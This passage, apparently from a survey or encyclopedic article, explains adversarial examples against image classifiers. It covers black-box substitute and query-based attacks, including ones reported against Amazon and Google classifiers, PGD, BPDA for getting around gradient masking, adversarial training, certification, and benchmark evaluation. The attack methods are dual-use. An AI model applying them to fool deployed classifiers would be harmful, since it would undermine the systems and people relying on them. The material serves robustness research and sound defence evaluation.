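The principle also determines how to test a defence. An attack that worked on earlier models may fail against a new defence only because it is poorly suited to that defence. For instance, some defences distort the gradients that an attacker would follow but leave the model's errors in place, which is called gradient masking. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to fit, perhaps by choosing another loss function or estimating the gradients from queries. Carlini and colleagues consider tests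 without such an attacker to be of very little value. Many defences that passed weaker tests later failed adaptive ones.

White-box tests are standard even though, as the 2018 article says, most realistic attackers reach a model only through a limited interface. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack under the same limits, because a well-informed attacker can ignore the extra information, but resisting black-box attacks does not guarantee resistance to white-box ones. According to *Obfuscated Gradients*, any credible threat model should at least let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training algorithm.

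Attackers must also keep to the stated threat model. If defenders claim that a defence withstands ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an attack with a small ℓ∞ norm but an ℓ2 norm above 1.5 does not refute the claim, though it may show that the defence has little practical use.

### Attacks through a substitute model

An attacker who lacks the target's parameters and attacks a substitute model instead first needs labelled examples to train it. The attacker may gather and label a separate training set, which requires no access to the target but can take a lot of work. The cheaper way is to let the target supply the labels. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did this with handwritten digits from MNIST:

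1. They started with 100 digits and asked the target to label them.
2. They trained a substitute model on those labels.
3. From each digit x they made a new image, x + λ · sign(∇ₓg(x)), where g is the substitute's output for the label that the target gave x, and λ is a step size.
4. They asked the target to label the new images, added them to the training set and trained the substitute again.
5. After several rounds, they used the fast gradient sign method on the substitute and submitted the results to the target.

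The third step chooses images for which the substitute's output changes quickly, so the queries help locate the target's boundaries between classes. Each round doubles the training set, from 100 images to 800 after three rounds and 102,400 after ten. To save queries, the team tried adding only 400 images per round after the third, which cut the ten-round total to 3,600. In tests on the team's own models, neural-network substitutes trained this way agreed with most kinds of target on about 77% to 83% of the test digits. They agreed with a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions, on only 48%.

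The team then attacked classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained automatically from the MNIST data. Using 800 queries and a substitute based on logistic regression, a simple linear model, they made Amazon's classifier mislabel 96.19% of attacked digits and Google's mislabel 88.94%. Amazon's classifier mislabeled only 7.83% of clean digits. It also used logistic regression, which probably helped the attack. A neural-network substitute reached 87.44% against it with 800 queries and 96.78% with 6,400. The Amazon test allowed large perturbations (ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1), and handwritten digits are an easy case. Still, the experiment shows that hiding a model's parameters, training data and type is not enough to protect it.

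### Attacks that use scores or labels

Many services return a score or probability with each label, and an attacker can use these numbers to estimate the gradient directly. The four-pixel classifier from the first section gives the image (0.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5) a score of −0.4. If the attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.01, the score becomes −0.37, so the slope for that pixel is 0.03/0.01 = 3. The attacker can find all four slopes with five queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel. The same method needs 785 queries for an MNIST digit. Against a neural network, the attacker must also estimate the gradient again after each step.

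ZOO, a 2017 attack, estimates gradients numerically. Two later methods, SPSA and NES, need fewer queries because they change many pixels at once in random directions. According to Carlini and colleagues, NES works with a limited number of queries but produces larger perturbations. SPSA works better when the loss is hard to optimise, but has many settings to tune.

Genetic algorithms use the scores without estimating a gradient. They make many variants of an input, keep those whose scores are closest to the wrong answer, and vary them again. According to the 2018 article, this takes many queries, which makes the attack easier to detect.

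If the service returns only labels, the attacker can still look for the point where the label changes. Suppose the attacker already has an image that the four-pixel classifier labels B, such as (0.5, 0.9, 0.2, 0.5). The label is still B halfway from this image to the original and three quarters of the way, but it is A at seven eighths. The boundary therefore lies between the last two points, and more queries can locate it as precisely as the attacker likes. The Boundary Attack (2017) also starts from a misclassified image, then moves along the boundary in small random steps towards the original, rejecting any step that restores the right label. It often finds perturbations about as small as those from the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries.

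By hiding the model's scores, a defender can block methods that depend on them, but this does not stop an attacker who needs only labels, like Lowd and Meek's spammers.

### Which models share mistakes

Substitute attacks depend on transfer, which occurs when an example made to fool one model also fools another. Papernot and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST for five kinds of model and for an ensemble in which the five vote. The five were neural networks, logistic regression, decision trees, linear support vector machines (SVMs) and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training images. The 2018 article reprints their results. Each figure below is the percentage of examples made on the model in the left-hand column that the model at the top misclassified.

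| Source | Neural network | Logistic regression | SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 38.27 | 23.02 | 64.32 | 79.31 | 8.36 | 20.72 |
| Logistic regression | 6.31 | 91.64 | 91.43 | 87.42 | 11.29 | 44.14 |
| SVM | 2.51 | 36.56 | 100.0 | 80.03 | 5.19 | 15.67 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 12.22 | 8.85 | 89.29 | 3.31 | 5.11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 11.75 | 42.89 | 82.16 | 82.95 | 41.65 | 31.92 |

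Adversarial examples often transferred between models, but the rates varied widely. Examples made on logistic regression fooled the SVM 91.43% of the time, while examples made on the SVM fooled logistic regression only 36.56% of the time. The neural network was the hardest to fool, and attacks made on other model types succeeded against it at most 11.75% of the time. Voting across an ensemble offered limited protection, since examples made on logistic regression still fooled the ensemble 44.14% of the time.

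Some of the low figures reflect weak attacks. The test used one model of each kind, so the 38.27% in the first cell is the attack's success rate against the network it was designed for. The decision-tree row is not comparable with the others because its perturbations were much smaller. They averaged 1.05% in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), while those made on the neural network, logistic regression and the SVM averaged 11.5%. The 2018 article's caption nevertheless describes all the perturbations as similar in size.

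Models of the same kind shared more mistakes than models of different kinds. In a separate test, Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Examples made on one logistic regression model fooled the others more than 94% of the time, and for neural networks the rate was at least 49%. An attacker who can guess the kind of model therefore has a considerable advantage. Later research extended the study of transfer beyond pairs of classifiers, and the survey *Beyond Boundaries* (2023) also covers transfer between tasks, types of data and hardware.

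### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues turned these ideas into a checklist for anyone testing a defence. They included each item because they knew of several faulty evaluations that it would have exposed. The most serious flaws come first, and to avoid them researchers should:

- state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, assume that the attacker knows the defence, and justify any norm limit;
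- attack the complete defence with strong methods adapted to it;
- release the code and the trained model;
- report accuracy on clean inputs, and show how it changes if the defence rejects suspicious inputs;
- confirm that attacks with many steps beat attacks with one, that a larger budget increases the success rate, and that a very large one reduces the model to guessing;
- plot the success rate against the budget until it reaches 100%;
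- check, input by input, that adaptive attacks do better than black-box attacks, transferred examples and random noise;
- describe every attack with all its settings.

Several items test the attack rather than the defence. For example, if a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, the white-box attack must be flawed, probably because of gradient masking. The checks on budgets work in the same way, but they apply only when the budget is measured as a distance, so they have no direct counterpart when the only limit is that a modified program must still work.

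A second group of items applies to many defences but not all. Researchers should use several distinct attacks, including one without gradients, one that needs only labels, and one transferred from a substitute as similar to the target as possible. They should check that doubling the number of steps no longer helps the attack, and try different settings and random starting points. If a defence is random, the attack should average over its randomness, and if part of the defence has no usable gradient, the attacker should replace that part with one that does. Researchers should also compare new results with earlier work. If they claim that an image defence is general, they should also test it against rotations, shifts, noise and common image corruptions.

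The remaining items apply to special cases. They include trying to prove robustness, testing at least 10,000 random perturbations per input, using both targeted and untargeted attacks, and removing parts of the defence to see which matter. Others are trying a new attack on defences already known to fail and considering whether a defence works on anything besides images.

Evaluators should also combine attacks input by input. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 5 of a set of ten, and another fools it on images 6 to 10. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image can fool the model on all ten, so the robust accuracy is 0%.

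Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences of the time did not satisfy them all.

### In a US taxonomy and EU law

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, which include classifiers, it lists the same three main attacker goals as Biggio and Roli: violating integrity, availability and privacy. It classes evasion as an integrity violation and has a separate entry for black-box evasion. For generative systems, such as chatbots, it adds misuse as a goal and has no entry for evasion. A prompt designed to make a chatbot err would meet the broad definition of an adversarial example, but NIST would more likely class it as prompt injection. Use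 of the taxonomy is voluntary.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will be binding on high-risk AI systems. Paragraph 5, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This is almost word for word the broad definition that OpenAI published in 2017, and neither definition sets a norm or budget.

The surrounding text covers only attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, whereas the broad definition applies whoever the attacker is. Article 15 also does not specify what the attacker knows or can do. It calls for measures "where appropriate" to the circumstances and risks, which leaves much of the threat model to the companies that build these systems and to future standards.

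Researchers commonly describe resistance to adversarial examples as a kind of robustness, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats adversarial examples under cybersecurity. The article's paragraph on robustness deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those of machine-learning research.

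The EU has postponed the high-risk duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

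## Robustness within a norm ball

Most research on defending image classifiers limits the size of the attacker's perturbation, measured in a chosen norm. In 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* found that more than fifty recent papers used the same rules, often without stating them: the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may add a perturbation of norm at most ε, and wins if the model then makes an error.

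### The definition and its assumptions

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state these rules exactly. Take an input x that the classifier f correctly labels y. A changed input x′ is a norm-bounded adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

where the last condition again keeps all m pixels within their legal range. The points within distance ε of x form the norm ball around it. Under the ℓ∞ norm this ball is really a box, because each pixel can move by up to ε whatever the others do.

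Papers differ on whether the model must classify the original input x correctly. Carlini and colleagues note that some require only that the perturbation change the model's answer. Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that an image the model gets wrong counts as an adversarial example when the starting point is a close neighbour that the model gets right.

The robust error is the probability that a random input has at least one error in its ball:

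P[ f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

Since δ may be zero, ordinary mistakes count too. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust error. For the four-pixel classifier, the smallest ℓ∞ change that flips a label is, as before, the size of the score divided by 9, as long as no pixel reaches its limit. Suppose that the test set has four images:

| Correct label | Score | Change needed | Result at ε = 0.05 | Result at ε = 0.15 |
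|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 0.044 | Wrong | Wrong |
| A | −1.8 | 0.2 | Right | Right |
| B | 1.08 | 0.12 | Right | Wrong |
| B | −0.2 | None | Wrong | Wrong |

Accuracy is 75% on the clean images, 50% at a budget of 0.05 and 25% at 0.15. Robust accuracy is an average over the data, so a model with high robust accuracy can still fail on a particular image.

The definition makes three assumptions:

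- The correct label stays the same throughout the ball. If it doesn't, the definition can count a right answer as an error. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, prove that for some data, a radius only slightly too large makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs.
- The attacker is handed the starting point, and can neither pick a more convenient one nor build an input from nothing.
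- Distance measures what matters. The attacker may make any change inside the ball, and no change outside it, however harmless that change would look.

### Projected gradient descent

Finding the worst point in a ball is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, according to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Researchers search for a bad point instead, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε, whereas PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Under the ℓ∞ norm it works as follows:

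1. Start at x, or at a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, or outside its legal range, move it back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

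In symbols, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))),

where Π is the correction in step 4, called a projection. The method climbs the loss, and the "descent" in its name refers to the loss with its sign reversed.

With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.02, the score of the four-pixel image rises from −0.4 to −0.22 and then to −0.04. A third full step would bring the total change in each pixel to 0.06, so the projection reduces that change to 0.05. The score ends at 0.05 and the label flips. A single step of 0.05 would have given the same result for this linear classifier, but in a neural network the gradient changes with the input, and many small steps can follow it where one large step overshoots.

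A search of this kind could get stuck at a local maximum of the loss and miss a much higher one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The local maxima it found were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much worse points than PGD does. The conjecture was reasonable for the networks they studied, but it gave no assurance about networks with misleading gradients.

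### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues then made the attack part of training. Instead of minimising the average loss on clean data, they chose the weights θ that minimise the average loss after the attacker has done its worst:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. If the defender could bring the whole expression close to zero, hardly any permitted attack would succeed. In practice, adversarial training alternates between the two:

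1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each one against the network's current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images, keeping the original labels.
4. Move on to the next batch, and attack it afresh with the new weights.

If the loss function is smooth and the attacker has found the true maximum, Danskin's theorem shows that step 3 makes progress on the combined problem, even though the attacker will respond to the new weights. Neural networks do not meet these conditions exactly, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

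"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (Madry et al., 2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples made with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale (ε = 8/255) and took seven steps of size 2. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% after normal training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which ran 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

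The success of adversarial training depended heavily on the network's size. A small network that could learn to classify clean images gave every image the same label when trained on attacked ones. The quality of the attack used in training also mattered. A network trained with the fast gradient sign method at large budgets learned to handle that method's narrow range of perturbations but had no resistance to PGD.

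Attacking every training image with seven steps takes about eight gradient computations per update instead of one, so researchers keep looking for faster methods. These can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks during training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest fast method failed in about half of its runs. With a safeguard added, it did not fail in any of four runs on CIFAR-10 and gave a small network, ResNet-18, a robust accuracy of 50.45%. Only a multi-step method did better in that comparison, and it required several times as much computation.

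### What tests and proofs establish

A successful attack proves that a model fails on an input, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Mu and Lim estimate that even an MNIST digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours within its ball, and an attack visits only a few of them. The accuracy left after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

A certificate is a proof that the label is constant throughout the ball, and certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. If an attack fools a model on 50 of 100 images and certificates cover 30 of the others, the robust accuracy is between 30% and 50%, because the attack failed on the remaining 20 images but no certificate covers them. The gap between the two bounds is often large.

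*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods of certification from conservative ones. An exact method always determines whether the ball contains an error, but in 2019 none worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. A conservative method may fail to certify an image even when the ball contains no error, but it can handle larger networks.

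Their own method, randomised smoothing, is conservative and works with any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

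can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution has a share p of its probability below that point. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹ is 1.28 for the first and −1.28 for the second, and R is 0.64.

The proof considers the worst classifier that fits these probabilities. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy images. With two labels, A and B, the classifier labels 10% of the original cloud B. In the worst case, all of that 10% lies in the direction of the move, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. This boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.64. The attacker must move the cloud 0.64 to put half of it across the boundary, so any shorter move leaves A in the majority. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible if we know only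 p_A and p_B about the classifier.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network. The method estimates them from samples and uses cautious bounds, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user can set in advance. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the results were:

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean images |
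|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small compared with the ℓ2 norm of about 6 that results from changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet. More noise allows a larger radius but also hides more of the picture, which lowers accuracy on clean images. The proof applies to vectors of numbers and would need further work to guarantee anything about a file.

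### How gradient masking misled early tests

Most defences have no proof of robustness, and their reported robustness depends on how hard someone tried to break them. Gradient masking makes this problem worse because it can cause an attack to fail without removing the model's errors.

Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before it reaches the four-pixel classifier. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero. PGD starting from the original image never moves, and a test based on it would report that the image is safe at any perturbation size. But if the attacker shifts each pixel by 0.06 in the same direction as before, the image becomes (0.26, 0.96, 0.54, 0.56), which rounds to (0.3, 1.0, 0.5, 0.6). The score is 0.5 and the label flips. Rounding has only raised the smallest change that flips the label from about 0.044 to about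 0.05.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a simple way around this, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the complete model, rounding included, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step passed its input through unchanged. In the example, this recovers the slopes (3, 1, −4, 1), and PGD works again. Against random defences, the attacker can average the gradient, as the 2019 checklist later advised. When a defence runs a long chain of computation in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control, a change of variables can avoid the chain.

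The paper applied these techniques to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. Without any adversarial training their designers had added, six of those were at most 9% accurate against attacks adapted to them, while the seventh was 55% accurate. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not rely on masking, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 47%.

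Defenders responded by testing more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Yet the team broke all thirteen of the recent defences it took from leading conferences. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. Several designers had also combined their defence with adversarial training, but many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone because the attack used in training was too weak.

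The absence of known symptoms of gradient masking does not prove that a defence is sound. *Obfuscated Gradients* listed five such symptoms, all of which the 2019 checklist tests for, but cautioned that they might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had come to treat the absence of all five as proof. The problem is particularly relevant to defences that inject random noise.

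### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein wanted a test that did not depend on the skill or effort of the person running it. They traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss. When a network is extremely confident, the computer rounds the gradient of −ln p to zero. A defender can cause this by accident. If a network gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, the first has a probability of about 0.87. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 does not change the network's decisions, but the probability then rounds to 1 and PGD has no gradient to follow.

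Their replacement loss subtracts the highest other score from the correct class's score, divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and reverses the sign. In the example this gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, with or without the factor of 1,000. They also wrote a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.

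*AutoAttack* runs this improved PGD with each of the two losses, then adds an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation and a black-box attack that uses no gradients. A model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

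RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched in 2020, made that test the standard. It fixes the budgets at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, and its maintainers run AutoAttack on each model themselves. They exclude models with zero gradients, random outputs or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because no standard attack is reliable against these. The rules therefore also exclude randomised smoothing. Croce and colleagues accept this bias to keep the figures trustworthy, and they invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks on any listed model.

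Attacks designed for a specific defense can still lower its reported robustness. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, modifies a trained network so that it ignores small variations in its internal features. Its RobustBench score on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack is 75.28%. An attack that used BPDA to get around the modification reduced this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the original network. The RobustBench score on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, also fell, from 44.78% to 42.25%.

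### The best results so far

The highest known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 73.71%, from a very large network that was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images and classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly. The record was 66.56% in 2021, and Mądry and colleagues had earlier reached about 46% on a weaker test. Progress on the leaderboard has slowed. Every CIFAR-10 model on it dated from 2024 or earlier when Bunzel reviewed it in July 2026 (*VanillaBench*, 2026).

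For ImageNet, Bunzel reports a best robust accuracy of 62.12% at the smaller budget of 4/255, from a model with 78.80% accuracy on clean images. This model also uses MeanSparse, and the 62.12% comes from AutoAttack, so an adaptive attack might well lower it.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, and papers on defences seldom report by how much. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with normally trained ones. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, the robust models averaged 12.0 percentage points below the best normal model and 7.6 points below normal models of the same or similar design. On CIFAR-100, the gap with normal models of the same or similar design was 17.5 points. An operator whose model is rarely attacked could easily lose more from these extra mistakes than from attacks.

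### The case for a toy problem

Despite its assumptions, the definition has practical advantages. Two teams that use the same data, norm and budget can compare results because they are measuring the same quantity. A critic can refute a claim of robustness by producing perturbations within the budget that cause errors. Testing also takes few resources, as Goodfellow pointed out in his lecture. Without these properties, researchers could hardly have discovered that so many defences did not work.

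Carlini and colleagues also give a scientific reason to care about the result. Models match or beat people on many standard image tests, yet small perturbations can reduce their accuracy to the level of guessing, so robust accuracy measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy does not. Croce and colleagues list uses outside security for robustness to small perturbations, including transfer learning and making networks easier to interpret.

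Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the definition as a toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones, according to *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, which Goodfellow co-wrote. By 2018 the best solutions trained directly on the measure, as adversarial training does, and they did not seem to carry over to other threat models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports the same limitation. It adds that adversarial training scales poorly to large models, and that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

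## Three definitions of a successful attack

A norm ball limits how far the attacker may change an input, but it doesn't define what counts as a successful attack. The robust error in the previous section compares the model's prediction on the changed input with the correct label of the original. Other papers make a different comparison, often without saying so. The choice hardly matters in most image experiments, but *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) shows that elsewhere it can change which model looks robust.

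Let f be the model, c the ground truth, x the original input and x′ a changed input within the attacker's budget. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three definitions of success:

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The model's answer differs from its earlier one.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the original's correct label.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the changed input itself. The error region is the set of all inputs that the model gets wrong, and the attacker tries to move x into it.

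The three definitions agree if two assumptions hold. Under initial correctness, f(x) = c(x), prediction change and corrupted instance are equivalent. Under truth proximity, c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ the attacker can reach, corrupted instance and error region are equivalent. Both assumptions are reasonable for an accurate image classifier and perturbations too small to see.

Diochnos and colleagues classify Szegedy and colleagues' work under the prediction-change definition and Mądry and colleagues' under the corrupted-instance definition. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, still uses the corrupted-instance definition.

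### A spam filter that asks for too much

Suppose a spam filter uses three yes-or-no features of a message: whether it advertises something (x₁), whether it comes from a stranger (x₂) and whether it contains a link (x₃). A message is spam if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, but the filter has learned to require x₃ as well. It therefore misclassifies only one of the eight possible messages, (1, 1, 0), which is a stranger's advertisement without a link.

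| Original | Change | Filter's answer | Correct label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | Flip x₃ | Spam → not spam | Spam → spam | Success | Success | Success |
| (1, 1, 1) | Flip x₁ | Spam → not spam | Spam → not spam | Success | Success | – |
| (1, 1, 0) | Flip x₁ | Not spam → not spam | Spam → not spam | – | Success | – |
| (1, 1, 0) | Flip x₃ | Not spam → spam | Spam → spam | Success | – | – |
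| (0, 1, 0) | Flip x₁ | Not spam → not spam | Not spam → spam | – | – | Success |

If the spammer removes the link from (1, 1, 1), the message is still spam but passes the filter, so the attack succeeds under all three definitions. If the spammer removes the advertisement instead, the message is no longer spam and the filter correctly passes it, but the attack still succeeds under prediction change and corrupted instance. Removing the advertisement from (1, 1, 0) succeeds only under corrupted instance, although the filter classifies the new message correctly. Adding a link to (1, 1, 0) succeeds only under prediction change, even though it corrects the filter's mistake.

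In the last row, the spammer starts with a harmless message and adds an advertisement. The filter should change its answer but doesn't, so the spam gets through. This is a successful attack only under the error-region definition. Some stricter definitions are designed to exclude this case. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, requires that the model classify the original correctly and that both inputs belong to the same true class. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires the true label to stay the same. Both definitions accept only the first of the five changes above.

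The definitions can also rank models in opposite orders. Let all eight messages be equally likely, and let the attacker flip at most one feature. The table gives the share of messages on which the attacker can succeed:

| Rule | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: x₁ and x₂ | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| The filter: x₁ and x₂ and x₃ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "not spam" | 0% | 25% | 75% |

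By the first two measures, the correct rule is the least robust of the three and the useless one is the most robust. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, object to prediction change for this reason, since a network that always gives the same wrong answer satisfies it perfectly. Corrupted instance has a milder form of the same fault. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, proves that whenever the correct rule is, as here, a monotone conjunction (a rule that joins features with "and" and never uses "not"), it scores worse than a constant "no" if all inputs are equally likely and the attacker can flip one bit.

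Diochnos and colleagues found large differences in an experiment with strings of 100 random bits. They used a standard learning algorithm that starts by requiring all 100 features and drops a feature whenever a positive example lacks it. If the correct rule requires 20 features, only about one string in a million satisfies it, so the 7,232 training examples almost never include a positive one. The algorithm then keeps all 100 features and labels practically every string negative.

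An attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change that answer, which is the learned rule's robustness under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. To cause an actual error, the attacker only has to switch on the relevant features that are off, about 10 of the 20 on average. The correct answer then becomes "yes" while the learned rule still answers "no". Those two definitions therefore make this model look about five times as robust as it is.

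### How close the nearest error must be

Diochnos and colleagues also use the error-region definition to prove a limit on the robustness of every imperfect classifier of random bit strings. All strings of n bits are equally likely, and the attacker can flip a limited number of bits. If the model errs on 1% of strings before the attack, about 1.17√n flips are enough to raise its error rate to 50% when n is large. For n = 10,000, that is about 117 bits.

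The attacker succeeds on any string that the budget allows it to change into an error, so the most robust model is the one whose errors have the fewest other strings near them. An isoperimetric inequality identifies this arrangement. In the plane, a circle encloses a given area with the shortest boundary. Among bit strings, the corresponding shape is a Hamming ball, the set of all strings within some number of bit flips of a central string.

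Take the string of all zeros as the centre, so that the errors are the 1% of strings with the fewest ones. For n = 10,000, the number of ones averages 5,000 and has a standard deviation of √n/2 = 50. The lowest 1% of strings lie at least 2.33 standard deviations below the average, at about 4,884 ones or fewer. Half of all strings have 5,000 ones or fewer, so an attacker who can turn 117 ones into zeros can move any of them into the error region. In general, the number of flips that raises the error from μ to μ′ is about

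r = √n · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)) / 2,

where Φ⁻¹ is the function used for randomised smoothing in the previous section. Any other arrangement of the errors helps the attacker at least as much. Twice as many flips, about 2.34√n, raise the error to 99%. A version of the bound that holds for every n, large or small, needs up to 1.52√n flips to reach one half.

For n = 10,000, the 117 flips are 1.2% of the string, and the percentage shrinks as n grows. The theorem proves only that the harmful flips exist, and finding them might take an impractical amount of computation.

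*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the result to any concentrated space, where almost every point lies close to any set that holds at least half the probability. This covers all inputs whose components are independent, though with a worse constant than 1.17.

Real data do not fit these conditions neatly. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend heavily on each other, and almost no random string of pixels looks like a photograph. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their bound, like the others known at the time, does not cover images, speech or other data of practical interest. To apply it to images, researchers would first have to show that images are concentrated.

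Measurements suggest that concentration explains little of models' vulnerability. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated its effect for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that, in most settings, the best models were far less robust than concentration would allow. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) improved the estimate in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they found that concentration would allow an imperfect classifier to be more than 93% robust, whereas the best known model reached 73.71%. They did not build such a classifier, and one might be very hard to learn. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that the limits also depend on the labels, which concentration alone does not take into account.

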